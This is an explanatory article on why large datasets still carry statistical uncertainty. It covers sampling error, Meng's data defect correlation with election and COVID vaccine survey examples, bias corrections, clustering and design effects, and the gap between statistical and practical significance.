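# Why statistical uncertainty remains in very large datasets

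## What more data settles and what it leaves open

Statistical uncertainty is the doubt that remains about a quantity after someone has estimated it from data. Some of it comes from chance, since another batch of data collected in the same way would have given a slightly different answer. More data shrinks that part, and in a dataset of millions of records it can be too small to matter. Around 2008 some writers and engineers came close to saying that a large enough dataset leaves no uncertainty at all, and statisticians objected. Working out what each side got right takes a little of the mathematics of samples.

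### Standard errors, intervals and p-values

A *population* is the whole group that a question is about, such as every voter in a country. A *sample* is the part of the population that somebody has observed, and the sample size, n, is the number of observations in it. Suppose a pollster picks 1,000 voters at random and asks whether they support a ballot measure. Even if exactly half of all voters support it, the sample will rarely split 500 to 500. Support in the sample might be 48% or 51%, depending on who happened to be picked. This gap between the estimate and the true value, due only to chance, is the *sampling error*.

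Jacob Bernoulli proved the first version of the *law of large numbers* in a book published in 1713. In its modern form, the law applies to independent draws (the result of one doesn't change the probabilities for the next) from a population whose true average is μ. As the number of draws, n, grows, the probability that the sample average differs from μ by more than any fixed margin, however small, falls towards zero.

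The law does not give the speed, but a short calculation does. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single observation, a measure of how much individuals differ, so that σ² is its variance. The variances of independent observations add up, so the sum of n of them has variance nσ². The average is that sum divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves σ²/n. The square root of this is the *standard error*, the typical size of the sampling error:

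standard error = σ / √n

For a yes/no question with a true share p, σ equals √(p(1 − p)), which is largest, at 0.5, when opinion splits evenly. In large samples the estimates follow a bell curve around the truth, and about 95% of them land within 1.96 standard errors of it. Pollsters call that distance the margin of error. For a share near 50% it shrinks like this:

| Sample size | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
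|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many respondents. Going from a thousand respondents to a million narrows it only about 32-fold, but the resulting margin of about a tenth of a percentage point is precise enough for any decision about a ballot measure.

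A *confidence interval* is the range from the estimate minus the margin of error to the estimate plus the margin of error. If 52% of 1,000 respondents say yes, the 95% interval runs from about 48.9% to 55.1%. The 95% describes the procedure. If the poll were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true share, but the pollster cannot tell whether any particular interval does.

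The same arithmetic serves for testing a claim. The *null hypothesis* is the claim under test, usually that there is no effect or no difference; here, that voters split exactly 50–50. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of data at least as extreme as the data observed. With 52% of 1,000 respondents in favour, the p-value is about 0.2, so an even electorate would produce a result this lopsided in roughly one poll out of five. With 52% of a million respondents, the p-value is a decimal with more than 300 zeros after the point. Many fields call a result statistically significant when its p-value falls below 0.05. (A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The calculation takes the null hypothesis for granted from the start.)

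Both tools account only for sampling error. The margin of error for a million respondents would still be a tenth of a point if the pollster had phoned only homeowners.

### The case that data can replace theory and sampling

The phrase "big data" never had a settled meaning. Ekbia, Mattioli and colleagues (2015), in *Big data, bigger dilemmas*, cite a 2013 OECD meeting where all 150 delegates had heard the term but only about a tenth were prepared to define it. Many definitions start from volume, in petabytes (millions of gigabytes) and up. Harford (2014), in *Big Data*, more usefully points out that much of what companies analyse is "found data", the by-product of web searches, card payments and phones connecting to masts. Such data is cheap to collect and enormous in volume, but nobody designed it to answer the question at hand.

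Anderson (2008), the editor in chief of *Wired*, made the boldest claim for such data in the essay *The End of Theory*. Scientists learn to distrust correlations, which may be coincidences, so they model the underlying mechanism and test the model. Anderson argued that petabytes of data make this unnecessary: "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves." The main example was Google, which ranked pages by their incoming links without analyzing why one page was better than another, and translated between languages that its software did not understand. Anderson's best scientific example was the biologist J. Craig Venter, who discovered thousands of unknown species of bacteria and other life by sequencing DNA in bulk from seawater and air. Venter knew almost nothing about these organisms except that their sequences were unlike any others in the database. The example is strong, but it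 still relies on some theory, because identifying a new species from an unfamiliar sequence requires prior ideas about how much sequences vary within a species.

Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira made a more careful argument in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), based on experience with language software. They compare the Brown Corpus, a collection of a million English words, with the trillion words of English web text from which Google released counts of word sequences in 2006. The web text was full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences, but its size more than made up for these errors. Simple models built on more data did better than elaborate models built on less. The simple models stored how often each short run of words (an *n-gram*) occurred and used the counts as probabilities.

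Halevy and colleagues saw signs of a threshold in dataset size. James Hays and Alexei Efros had written a program that fills a hole in a photograph with material from other photographs. The program did poorly with thousands of photographs, but the same algorithm did well with millions. Halevy and colleagues concluded that for many tasks, a billion or so examples come close to covering every distinction that people care about. They also advised keeping rare events in the data, because much of the web consists of events that are individually rare but frequent taken together. This is a good answer to the worry that a large dataset mostly repeats the same few things.

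In *The Rise of Big Data* (2013), Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger argue that a random sample works for simple questions but fails for subgroups. If a subgroup makes up half a percent of voters, a poll of 1,000 contains about five of its members, too few to be useful. A random sample of a million contains about 5,000, which gives a margin of error of roughly 1.4 points. They think it is better still to collect everything, which they call "n = all".

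The mathematics is on their side here, if the data really are complete. When a pollster samples from a population of finite size N without asking anyone twice, the standard error carries an extra factor:

standard error = (σ / √n) × √((N − n) / (N − 1))

When the sample includes the whole population (n = N), the factor is zero, and so is the sampling error. Harford gives the example of an election, where officials count all the votes instead of estimating the result from a sample.

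The two also recommended tolerating messy data and settling for correlations where causes are hard to find. Their example was New York City, which had 200 inspectors to handle 25,000 complaints a year about overcrowded buildings, which are prone to fire. Analysts in the mayor's office combined records on all 900,000 buildings and looked for anything that correlated with past fires. They found, for example, that buildings with permits for exterior brickwork had fewer severe fires, and nobody needed to know why. Inspectors had been ordering people out of the building on 13% of their visits, and this rose to 70% once the city ranked complaints using these correlations. It helped that inspectors then visited the buildings, because they would have quickly noticed if the ranking was bad. Translation software has a similar advantage, since any bilingual reader can spot a bad sentence.

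Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger were also more cautious than their slogan. "We still need statistics," they wrote, and they warned that predictions are only probabilities.

### The replies

Anderson credited Peter Norvig, Google's research director and a co-author of the 2009 article, with saying that all models are wrong and that one can increasingly succeed without them. In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig denied having said this and called it silly. He also reported that Anderson, asked about the essay later that summer, had answered, "I was going for a reaction." The extreme position therefore had few real defenders, and Anderson himself may not have believed it.

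In Norvig's counterexample, someone flips a coin 1,000 times, gets 513 heads, and predicts a 51.3% chance of heads on the next flip. Even this prediction rests on a theory that the future will be like the past, and on another that the price of gold and countless other things do not affect the coin. Norvig's own spelling corrector, built from data, likewise relied on the assumptions that patterns of words stay stable over time and that small typing errors are more common than large ones. Norvig agreed with Anderson that very large datasets change how science works, and thought that they lead to new kinds of models. A post on the blog *Earning My Turns*, also titled *The End of Theory* (2008), similarly argued that without constraints in the underlying statistical models, the patterns found by pattern-finding algorithms "would be mere coincidences".

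Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, expanded on the worry about coincidences in an *IEEE Spectrum* interview, *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data* (Gomes, 2014). He expected an epidemic of false positives, meaning effects that analysts declare real where there are none. He explained that people want to test more hypotheses as their data grows, and that if the number of hypotheses grows faster than "the statistical strength of the data", many of their conclusions will be noise.

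Uncertainty can remain as databases grow because they gain columns as well as rows. Suppose a table has one row per person and one column per attribute, such as living in Beijing or cycling to work. Each combination of attributes is a hypothesis about what might predict a disease. With yes/no columns, a combination can require a yes in a given column, require a no, or ignore the column, so k columns allow 3^k combinations. Twenty columns give about 3.5 billion, and 168 columns give more than 10^80, a common estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Adding rows improves precision only in proportion to √n, where n is the number of rows. Jordan said that for any outcome, some combination will predict it perfectly by chance alone.

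Jordan thought some fraction of the hypotheses from such an analysis would be useful, but said, "You just won't know which fraction." Jordan's remedy was to put error bars around all predictions to show how far off each may be, a practice missing from much of the machine-learning literature of the time. Jordan compared the problem to building thousands of bridges without any engineering science, in which case many would fall down. Civil engineers eventually learned to give guarantees, and Jordan expected the equivalent for data to take decades.

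Jordan wrote the introduction to the National Research Council's *Frontiers in Massive Data Analysis* (2013). The report similarly warns that analysts can turn data into something that resembles knowledge but is not, and that it can be quite hard to know this has happened.

Harford lists four claims that enthusiasts made for big data: that it is uncannily accurate, and that it removes the need for sampling, for causes and for models. David Spiegelhalter, a Cambridge statistician, said that at worst these could be "complete bollocks". He said the problems of small datasets also occur in big ones: "They don't disappear because you've got lots of the stuff. They get worse." Yet he also called Google Translate an amazing achievement.

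This is consistent, because the two camps were partly discussing different tasks. A translation program or search engine has to produce good enough output most of the time, and its users find out when it fails. A scientist who reports that a drug raises the risk of stroke by 10% has to say how wrong that number might be, often years before anyone can check it. Anderson and the Google researchers mostly cited successes at the first kind of task, which are weak evidence about the second.

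Jordan soon objected, on a Berkeley laboratory's blog, to how the magazine had framed the interview. Bob, a contributor to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, saw this as another case of a journalist getting a technical subject wrong. Gomes replied in the comments there that the interview was on tape, that Jordan had seen and approved the edited text, and that the complaint was about the headline, which an editor had written. Jordan had not seen the headline or the opening paragraph before publication. Gomes also quoted Jordan's concession that the core of the article "was actually me in my own words". If Gomes is right, the magazine printed Jordan's answers accurately, though this is only one side's account. The framing did overstate what Jordan said. The opening paragraph calls analytical catastrophes on the scale of a national epidemic of collapsing bridges "likely", whereas Jordan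 had described what happens if people ignore error bars, and had said that some of their predictions would still solve real problems.

In one of the printed answers, Jordan said that companies had promised too much and that within two to five years people would declare that big data had come and gone. He predicted a "big-data winter" in which money for data analysis would be very hard to get. That put the bust between late 2016 and late 2019, and it did not come. Gartner (2015), a technology research firm, surveyed 437 members of its research panel and found that more than three-quarters of companies were investing in big data or planned to within two years, slightly more than in 2014, although growth had slowed. That August Gartner dropped big data from its yearly chart of emerging technologies. BigDATAwire's *Why Gartner Dropped Big Data Off the Hype Curve* (2015) quotes the analyst responsible,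 Betsy Burton, as saying that big data had become prevalent across many technologies and no longer counted as emerging. Machine learning joined the chart the same year. Spending continued as the term "big data" became less common, with more and more of it under the names of machine learning and artificial intelligence.

Jordan was wrong about funding, but the argument about hypotheses and error bars does not depend on budgets, so the boom that followed neither confirmed nor refuted it.

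### From a large n to a negligible error

The standard error of an estimate, σ/√n, becomes very small when n is enormous, but the error in the estimate may still be large enough to matter.

The first two statements can both be true and the conclusion false, because the standard error measures sampling error and the conclusion is about all error. Suppose that an estimate also has a *bias*, b, an error that pushes it the same way however many cases anyone collects. Then its average squared error is

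b² + σ²/n

and only the second term contains n. With a bias of two points, the poll of 1,000 has a typical error of about 2.5 points, and the poll of a million has a typical error of 2.0. The million respondents bought half a point. The printed margin, meanwhile, fell from 3.1 points to 0.1, so the larger poll is slightly more accurate and looks far more accurate than it is.

For the conclusion to follow, five further conditions have to hold. People who make the argument rarely state them.

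1. The cases represent the population and are independent of one another. If some kinds of people are more likely than others to enter the data, the average can settle on a number other than μ. If the cases come in clumps that resemble each other, the variances no longer simply add, and n exaggerates how much the analyst has learned. "n = all" amounts to a claim that nobody is missing. The American Statistical Association (2014) asked for scepticism at exactly this point, because a systematic error can pass for a pattern of interest.

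2. The analyst fixed the questions in advance, and there are not too many of them. The 95% belongs to one interval, for one question chosen before anyone looked at the answers. A person who computes 200 such intervals should expect about ten to miss, and those may well be the ten that look most interesting. This is the condition that Jordan thought large databases would break.

3. The cases of interest are common. The n in the formula counts the cases that bear on the question, which can be far fewer than the rows in the file. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, a dataset of a million people contains about ten patients, and an average over those patients is as shaky as any average of ten. The billion examples of Halevy and colleagues are a bet that a large enough collection will hold plenty of nearly everything.

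4. The future resembles the past. The average μ belongs to the population at the time when someone drew the sample. A million answers in September fix the September share to a tenth of a point, and using that number for November takes Norvig's assumption about the coin.

5. The data pin the model down. A poll estimates a single number, and enough answers leave no room for a rival value. A model that predicts who will fall ill may contain millions of adjustable numbers, or *parameters*, and many different settings of them can fit the same records about equally well. Two such settings can then give the same new patient different risks, and the records already collected provide no reason to prefer either.

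## Large samples that carry little information

More than 2.3 million people answered the *Literary Digest* magazine's poll on the US presidential election of 1936, and the magazine predicted the wrong winner. With a sample that large, the standard error of a vote share is about 0.03 percentage points, so the error came almost entirely from bias (the b in b² + σ²/n) rather than chance. The poll was biased because the people who answered it differed from the rest of the electorate. Bias can also have other sources. In health records, for example, sicker people take more drugs, which can make a harmless drug look dangerous.

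Survey researchers had long warned about this kind of bias without quantifying it. Xiao-Li Meng, a Harvard statistician, quantified it in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018). The work began when an agency asked him whether to trust a survey of 5% of the population or an administrative dataset covering 80%.

### An exact formula for the error

In a population of N people, each person j has a value G_j, such as 1 if the person supports a candidate and 0 otherwise. Each person also has a marker R_j, which is 1 if the dataset includes that person and 0 otherwise. The dataset holds n people, a fraction f = n/N of the population.

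Multiplying each G by R removes everybody outside the dataset, so the dataset's average is

(sum of R_j × G_j) / (sum of R_j)

with both sums running over the whole population. Now divide the top and the bottom by N. The top becomes the population average of the product RG, and the bottom becomes f. Subtracting the true average of G gives the error:

error = average(RG)/f − average(G) = [average(RG) − f × average(G)] / f

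Since f is itself the population average of R, the expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and G. A covariance equals a correlation times the two standard deviations. R is a yes/no variable with share f, so its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Write d for the correlation between R and G, and σ for the standard deviation of G. Then

error = d × √(f(1 − f)) × σ / f = d × √((N − n)/n) × σ

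Meng calls d the *data defect correlation*. It is the correlation, across the population, between a person's value and whether that person is in the data. The square root measures how much of the population is missing, and σ measures how much people's values differ.

The derivation uses only algebra and makes no assumptions about how the data came about, so it holds exactly for a random poll, a web survey or a tax register if the recorded values are true. But nobody can calculate d from the dataset alone, because R equals 1 for everyone in it. An analyst has to get the true average from another source, such as an election count, and work backwards to d.

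### What random sampling buys

In a random sample, d is zero on average, but in any one sample chance will push it slightly up or down. To see how far, take the squared standard error for a sample drawn from a finite population, (σ²/n) × (N − n)/(N − 1), and set it equal to the average square of Meng's error, average(d²) × ((N − n)/n) × σ². Nearly everything cancels, leaving

average(d²) = 1/(N − 1)

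so d is typically about 1/√N. For the roughly 140 million Americans who voted in 2016, that is 0.00008.

This is why pollsters can ignore the size of the population. When n is much smaller than N, the missing-people factor is close to √N/√n, and multiplying it by σ and a d of about 1/√N gives the familiar σ/√n. Meng compares this to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough if the cook has stirred well, however big the pot.

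When people select themselves into the data, nothing holds d down to 0.00008. Dividing Meng's formula by the usual standard error gives

error / standard error = d × √(N − 1)

If d stays fixed as the population grows, the error measured in standard errors grows with √N. A correlation of 0.005 puts the estimate 5 standard errors from the truth in a population of 1 million, and 50 in a population of 100 million.

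### Two elections

Meng guessed that all the polls before the 2016 US election put together might have reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. Suppose that the data defect correlation for supporting Donald Trump was −0.005. With 99 people missing for each one present, and σ = 0.5 for an evenly split electorate,

error = −0.005 × √99 × 0.5 ≈ −0.025

or 2.5 points too low. A simple random sample has a standard error of 2.5 points when 0.5/√n = 0.025, which makes n = 400. That 400 is the *effective sample size* of the 2.3 million responses. In general it is approximately

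effective sample size = n/(N − n) × 1/d²

An analyst who treated the responses as a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.06 points, but the estimate would be about 76 standard errors from the true value.

A very small difference in response rates can produce this. If 1% of voters respond overall, a correlation of −0.005 between supporting Trump and responding means that about 0.95% of Trump's supporters respond, compared with 1.05% of other voters.

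The 2.3 million responses are hypothetical, but the correlation comes from real data. The Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey, had 64,600 respondents in 2016, and voter records confirmed that 35,829 of them had voted. Meng compared those voters' stated preferences with the official count in each state. The state correlations centred on zero for Hillary Clinton's supporters, but for Trump's they were almost all negative and centred near −0.005.

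Meng also checked how the errors changed with the size of a state's electorate. If d is the same everywhere, the logarithm of the error (in standard errors) should rise by 0.5 for each unit of log N. If people enter the data at random, it should not rise. The slope was 0.44 for Trump, with a standard error of 0.09, and 0.15 for Clinton, with a standard error of 0.16. The usual 95% intervals contained Clinton's share in 26 of 51 places (the states and Washington, DC) and Trump's in three, all small. Meng deliberately used raw figures, without the weighting that a pollster would apply before publishing, so the results measure who responded and not how well pollsters did.

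The pattern recurred eight years later. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis on the same survey's 60,000 respondents from 2024 and found a correlation of −0.0030 for Trump after allowing for turnout. Using all respondents, the state samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, but their effective sizes ranged only from 12 to 22. The 4,222 respondents in Texas gave as much information as a random sample of 19, only two more than the effective size of Wyoming's sample of 88.

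Is it really the population that does the damage? The survey reached a roughly similar fraction of voters in every state, so large states also had large samples, and these data can't separate N from n. There is a simpler reading. If Trump's supporters are everywhere about 10% less likely to respond, every state's estimate is about 2.5 points too low, whatever its population. The error stays put, and the standard error shrinks underneath it as the sample grows. This predicts the same slope of 0.5 and needs no law about populations. It also shows what happens to a 95% confidence interval with a constant bias of 2.5 points:

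| Sample size | Printed margin (points) | Share of intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 | 92% |
| 400 | 4.9 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 65% |
| 2,500 | 2.0 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.1% |

Small polls get some protection from their own wide margins. Meng's summary was: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

### How close to "all" is close enough

Few real datasets reach the "n = all" of Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger, and the cost of stopping short is easy to work out. The population average is a mixture of the recorded people and the missing people, so

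error = (1 − f) × (average of the recorded − average of the missing)

If a fifth of the population is missing from the data, and support for a measure is 10 points lower in that group than among everyone else, the estimate is 2 points too high.

Data on half a population can therefore carry little information. With f = 1/2 and a data defect correlation of 0.05, which most researchers would call negligible, the effective sample size is 400. For US voters in 2016, 115 million records would be only as informative as a random sample of 400. A 5-point difference between the recorded half and the missing half is enough to cause this loss.

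Meng concluded that large administrative datasets can still be useful. He compared one covering 80% of US eligible voters with a random survey of 1% in which 60% of the people respond. The missing-people factor is 0.5 for the large dataset and nearly 13 for the survey, so the large dataset is more accurate unless its data defect correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. Suppose non-response has made the survey's correlation five times what pure random sampling would give. Then the large dataset is more accurate as long as its correlation is below 0.0068. That limit is higher than any correlation in the 2016 state data, so Meng would trust the large dataset. At 50% coverage the limit falls to 0.0034, which is well within the range in the election data, and the choice is no longer clear.

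Covering a large fraction of a population is a real advantage, but the number of rows is a poor guide to that fraction. One of Meng's examples is a set of US wage records that covers more than 90% of the workforce but leaves out every federal employer. The records might give a good estimate of average pay in the whole economy, but they contain nothing on the pay of federal staff.

Nobody can even list the members of some populations. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, apply sampling theory to the photographs that engineers use to test image-recognition software, and argue that no collection will ever be large enough. Their stronger argument is that nobody knows how to draw photographs at random from the visible world. Engineers therefore take what search engines and volunteers supply, and collecting more from the same sources leaves the bias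 unchanged. Goldman and Tsotsos also argue that even a billion images are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, but this argument is weak because a billion *random* images would be plenty for any population. They allow exceptions, such as every X-ray taken at one hospital in a year, which might pass for a random sample of that hospital's X-rays if the images change little from year to year.

### The vaccine surveys of 2021

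Elections are one of the few occasions when surveys can be checked against the true answer. The COVID-19 vaccination campaign was another, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published counts of people who had received a first dose. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, including Meng, compared three surveys with those counts in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021). The last column of this table gives the size of the random sample whose standard error would equal the survey's error, calculated as (0.5/error)².

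| Survey | How it reached people | Responses | Error, May 2021 | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | Invitations to randomly chosen Facebook users | about 250,000 a week | 17 points | 9 |
| Census Household Pulse | Emails and texts to households at randomly chosen addresses | about 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points | 13 |
| Axios–Ipsos | Online panel recruited by random address | about 1,000 a week | 4.2 points | about 140 |

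The Facebook survey put vaccine uptake at 70% when the CDC's figure was 53%, according to Harvard University's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). A random sample of 250,000 would have a margin of error of 0.2 points, but Bradley and colleagues estimated that the Facebook survey's effective sample size in April was below 10. The smallest survey's 95% intervals contained the official rate in 10 of 11 waves, close to the expected share.

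One week's error is partly due to chance, so the 140 is only a rough estimate, but the gap between 9 and 250,000 is too wide to be due to chance alone.

All three surveys used random selection somewhere in their design, but most of the people whom Facebook and the Census Bureau invited never answered. Facebook weighted its responses by age and gender, which lowered women's share of the US respondents from 67% to 52%, close to their 51% share of adults. The weights did not adjust for education. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) report in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* that only 21% of the weighted respondents had less than a college education, compared with 39% of US adults. Better-educated people were probably also quicker to get vaccinated, which would have made the estimate too high.

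### The reply from the survey's designers

Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani helped to design and run the Facebook survey at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Big data, big problems* (2021), they agreed that its vaccination figures were too high but objected to judging the whole survey by those figures alone. The survey was designed to catch sudden rises in COVID symptoms in individual cities and counties, which takes tens of thousands of answers a day but does not require getting the national level right.

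If every state's figure is 15 points too high, the states still come out in the right order. Reinhart and Tibshirani therefore asked how large a random sample would have to be to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as their survey did. They simulated random samples of many sizes, 1,000 times each, and compared the resulting rankings with the official one. For 27 March 2021, one of the survey's worst dates, the answer was nearly 4,000 people. Official rates then all lay between 20% and 40%, so close together that even 20,000 random respondents would have ranked the states only moderately well. For some earlier weeks the answer was over 70,000, and by summer it was 15,000 to 20,000. (The preprint to which they were replying had valued the survey at 20 people. Twenty people cannot rank 50 states.)

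Reinhart and Tibshirani also showed that the data defect correlation can rise even if nobody becomes less willing to respond. In their example, half the population is wary of vaccines. The wary are half as likely as the others to be vaccinated and a quarter as likely to answer the survey. When 15% of the population has had a dose, the survey estimate is 18%, and when 60% has, it is 72%. The error grows from 3 percentage points to 12, although everyone's chance of responding stays the same. Bradley and colleagues had given the same caveat, but Reinhart and Tibshirani took it to mean that the correlation is a poor measure of data quality over time.

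However, the survey in this example would have overstated the trend, reporting a 54-point rise in uptake when the actual rise was 45 points. A bias that grows with the quantity being measured distorts trends as well as levels, and Bradley and colleagues found that the two big surveys overstated how fast vaccination was rising.

Reinhart and Tibshirani also object that Meng's formula holds only if the recorded values are true. Suppose an interviewer were so intimidating that everyone in a perfect random sample of a half-vaccinated population claimed to have had the vaccine. An analyst who put the 50-point error into the formula would get a large data defect correlation, although the selection was flawless. Milder misreporting may have occurred in 2021. The two big surveys asked people directly whether they had had a vaccine. Axios–Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, with "Yes, I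 have received the vaccine" as one of the answers, which might make it easier to admit to being unvaccinated. Reinhart and Tibshirani offer this as speculation, since nobody had tried both wordings on the same population.

So nobody knows how much of the 17-point error came from who answered and how much from what they answered. The split doesn't affect Bradley and colleagues' main conclusion, because a health official who planned around the 70% figure was off by 17 points whatever the cause, and the tiny margin of error did not reflect that error. Reinhart and Tibshirani show that effective sample size depends on what the data are used to estimate. The same answers carried as much information as a random sample of about 10 people for the national level, but thousands for the order of the states. Even by their own estimate, 250,000 weekly responses carried only as much information as a random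 sample of somewhere between 4,000 and a little over 70,000.

The same Facebook survey ran in India, where its estimates of the vaccination level were even less accurate. Yang and colleagues compared its 25,000 weekly responses, and a telephone survey of about 2,700 people a week, with the Indian government's vaccination records. The Facebook survey had an average error of 37 percentage points and a median effective sample size of 2. The telephone survey had an average error of 14 points and a median effective sample size of 9. Only 40% of Indian adults used Facebook actively, and about three-quarters of those were men. After weighting, 74% of the Facebook respondents had been to college, compared with 13% of adults in the census.

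The telephone survey is the more worrying of the two because it shows that a sample can match the population on every variable anyone checks and still be wrong on the one that matters. It had a random design, and after weighting, its respondents closely matched the census on age, gender, education and the urban-rural split, but its estimate was still off by 14 points.

*Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) reports similar errors in 34 German surveys of vaccination among people aged 18 to 59. The estimates ranged from 10.7 percentage points below the benchmark to 17.8 above it, with a median error of 9.8 points, and 29 of the 34 differed from it by more than chance would explain.

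The Facebook survey estimated comparisons more accurately than overall rates, as Reinhart and Tibshirani would expect. In the preprint of the Indian study, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) estimated that for the week-to-week change in vaccination, the survey was about as accurate as a random sample of 10,000 people in the United States and 1,900 in India. For the gap in vaccination between American men and women, the equivalent random sample was about 2,000 people, compared with 7 for the overall rate in the same period. The median error in the weekly US change was 0.7 percentage points, but if errors of that size were all in the same direction, they would add up to nearly 10 points over the study's 14 weeks.

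### Correcting a sample that is not random

The usual correction is weighting, which counts underrepresented kinds of people more heavily. Meng doubts that it can fix a very large dataset. Weights often reduce the data defect correlation, but they rest on guesses about who responds and why, and nothing suggests that they can bring it anywhere near 1/√N. Uneven weights also add error.

Chooi instead took the average correlation from 2016, assumed that it still held in 2024, and subtracted the bias it implied from the raw state estimates. This reduced the typical error in Trump's share from 13 points to 5, using only information that a pollster could have had before election day. However, one success with the same candidate on the ballot is weak evidence for the method. Chooi warns that the correlation might shift, especially if the survey changes how it finds respondents.

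In *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026) reviewed the main corrections and tested a dozen estimators in cases where the true values were known. Some corrections estimate each person's chance of being in the data and weight by its inverse. Others predict the outcome from characteristics such as age and sex, and apply the predictions to the whole population. "Doubly robust" methods do both, and work if either the inclusion model or the outcome model is right.

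One test used about 1.5 million census survey records from California as the population and estimated the share of people with public health coverage in each of 281 areas. It drew a random sample of about 7,300 people and a biased "opt-in" sample of about 74,000. Whether a person opted in depended partly on income, which was not available to the corrections. The bias was set at three levels to match errors found in real opt-in surveys. At those levels, the 74,000 uncorrected records carried about as much information as 255, 64 and 7 randomly sampled ones.

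The next table gives the typical error for an area and, in brackets, how often the 95% intervals contained the true value. The middle column shows results from combining the two samples after weighting the opt-in records by age, race and sex. In the last column, the weights also use health coverage itself, which is possible only when the random sample includes data on it.

| Bias of the raw opt-in sample | Random sample alone | Both, weighted by age, race, sex | Both, weighted by coverage as well |
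|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 5.7 points (95%) | 3.3 points (81%) | 2.2 points (95%) |
| 6 points | 5.7 points (95%) | 5.4 points (44%) | 2.4 points (94%) |
| 19 points | 5.7 points (95%) | 16.8 points (0.1%) | 4.0 points (77%) |

Ordinary demographic weighting helped when the bias was mild and did great harm when it was severe. Even in the mild case, its intervals were too narrow. The results in the last column are much better because asking a modest random sample the same question shows how the big sample is biased. Without such a sample, the analyst usually can't tell which row applies. For analysts unsure of the opt-in data's quality, Kawano and colleagues recommend giving those data less weight the more they disagree with the random sample. In their test, this helped somewhat when the bias was mild and did almost no harm when it was severe.

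### Records that resemble one another

Even a dataset that represents its population perfectly can hold little information if its records come in *clusters*, groups whose members resemble each other. Patients at the same hospital share doctors and equipment, and a thousand readings from one watch all describe the same person.

Suppose the data consist of k clusters with m records each, so n = km. Let ρ be the correlation between two records from the same cluster, and let different clusters be independent. The total of one cluster has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², so its variance is

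mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Adding up k clusters multiplies this by k, and turning the total into an average divides it by n². The result is

variance of the average = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*, the ratio of the variance to what it would be for a simple random sample of the same size. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

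If a million records fall into 1,000 equal clusters and the correlation within clusters (ρ) is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05, or about 51. The million records then carry about as much information as 20,000 independent ones. For a share near 50%, the standard error is 0.36 percentage points instead of 0.05. A scatter plot of pairs of records with a correlation of 0.05 would look like noise, but the effect is large because each record is correlated with 999 others.

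What to collect next depends heavily on this:

| Clusters | Records per cluster | Total records | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 16,800 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 19,600 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 168,000 |

With 1,000 clusters and an intracluster correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size cannot exceed 20,000, however many records are collected. Going from a hundred thousand records to ten million raises it by less than a fifth. Spreading a million records over ten times as many clusters raises it more than eightfold.

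Clustering is much easier to deal with than selection because it can be seen in the data. An analyst can calculate the average for each cluster and divide the standard deviation of those averages by √k, where k is the number of clusters. If the clusters are equal in size, this gives a valid standard error without requiring the within-cluster correlation ρ. The analyst does need to know which records belong together. If one person appears under five accounts, or a hospital's name is missing from its files, the analyst will treat related records as independent, and the standard error will be too small.

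## Significance tests when the sample is huge

A significance test on a million records works as designed when the records represent their population and the analyst has corrected for clustering. But the test only checks whether a difference is zero, and readers usually want to know whether the difference is big enough to matter.

### Real differences too small to matter

Take two groups of n people each, where individual values have standard deviation σ. Each group's average has variance σ²/n, so the difference between the averages has variance 2σ²/n and standard error σ√(2/n). If the true averages are δ standard deviations apart, the observed difference divided by its standard error, called z, will typically be about

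z = δ × √(n/2)

A z beyond 1.96 in either direction gives a p-value below 0.05. For a difference of 0.01 standard deviations:

| People per group | Typical z | p-value at that z | Share of such studies with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 11% |
| 100,000 | 2.2 | 0.025 | 61% |
| 1,000,000 | 7.1 | 0.0000000000015 | nearly 100% |

In adult height, 0.01 standard deviations is less than a millimetre. If two groups' average heights differed by this much and you picked one person at random from each, the person from the taller group would be taller 50.3% of the time.

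The two groups of a million people really do differ, so the significant result is not a false positive. If the true difference were exactly zero, p would fall below 0.05 only 5% of the time, whatever the sample size. The mistake is to treat *statistical significance* as *practical significance*, which means a difference large enough to affect a decision. A confidence interval makes this mistake harder to make because it shows the likely size of the difference. Here it runs from about 0.007 to 0.013 standard deviations, so the difference is very small and very precisely measured.

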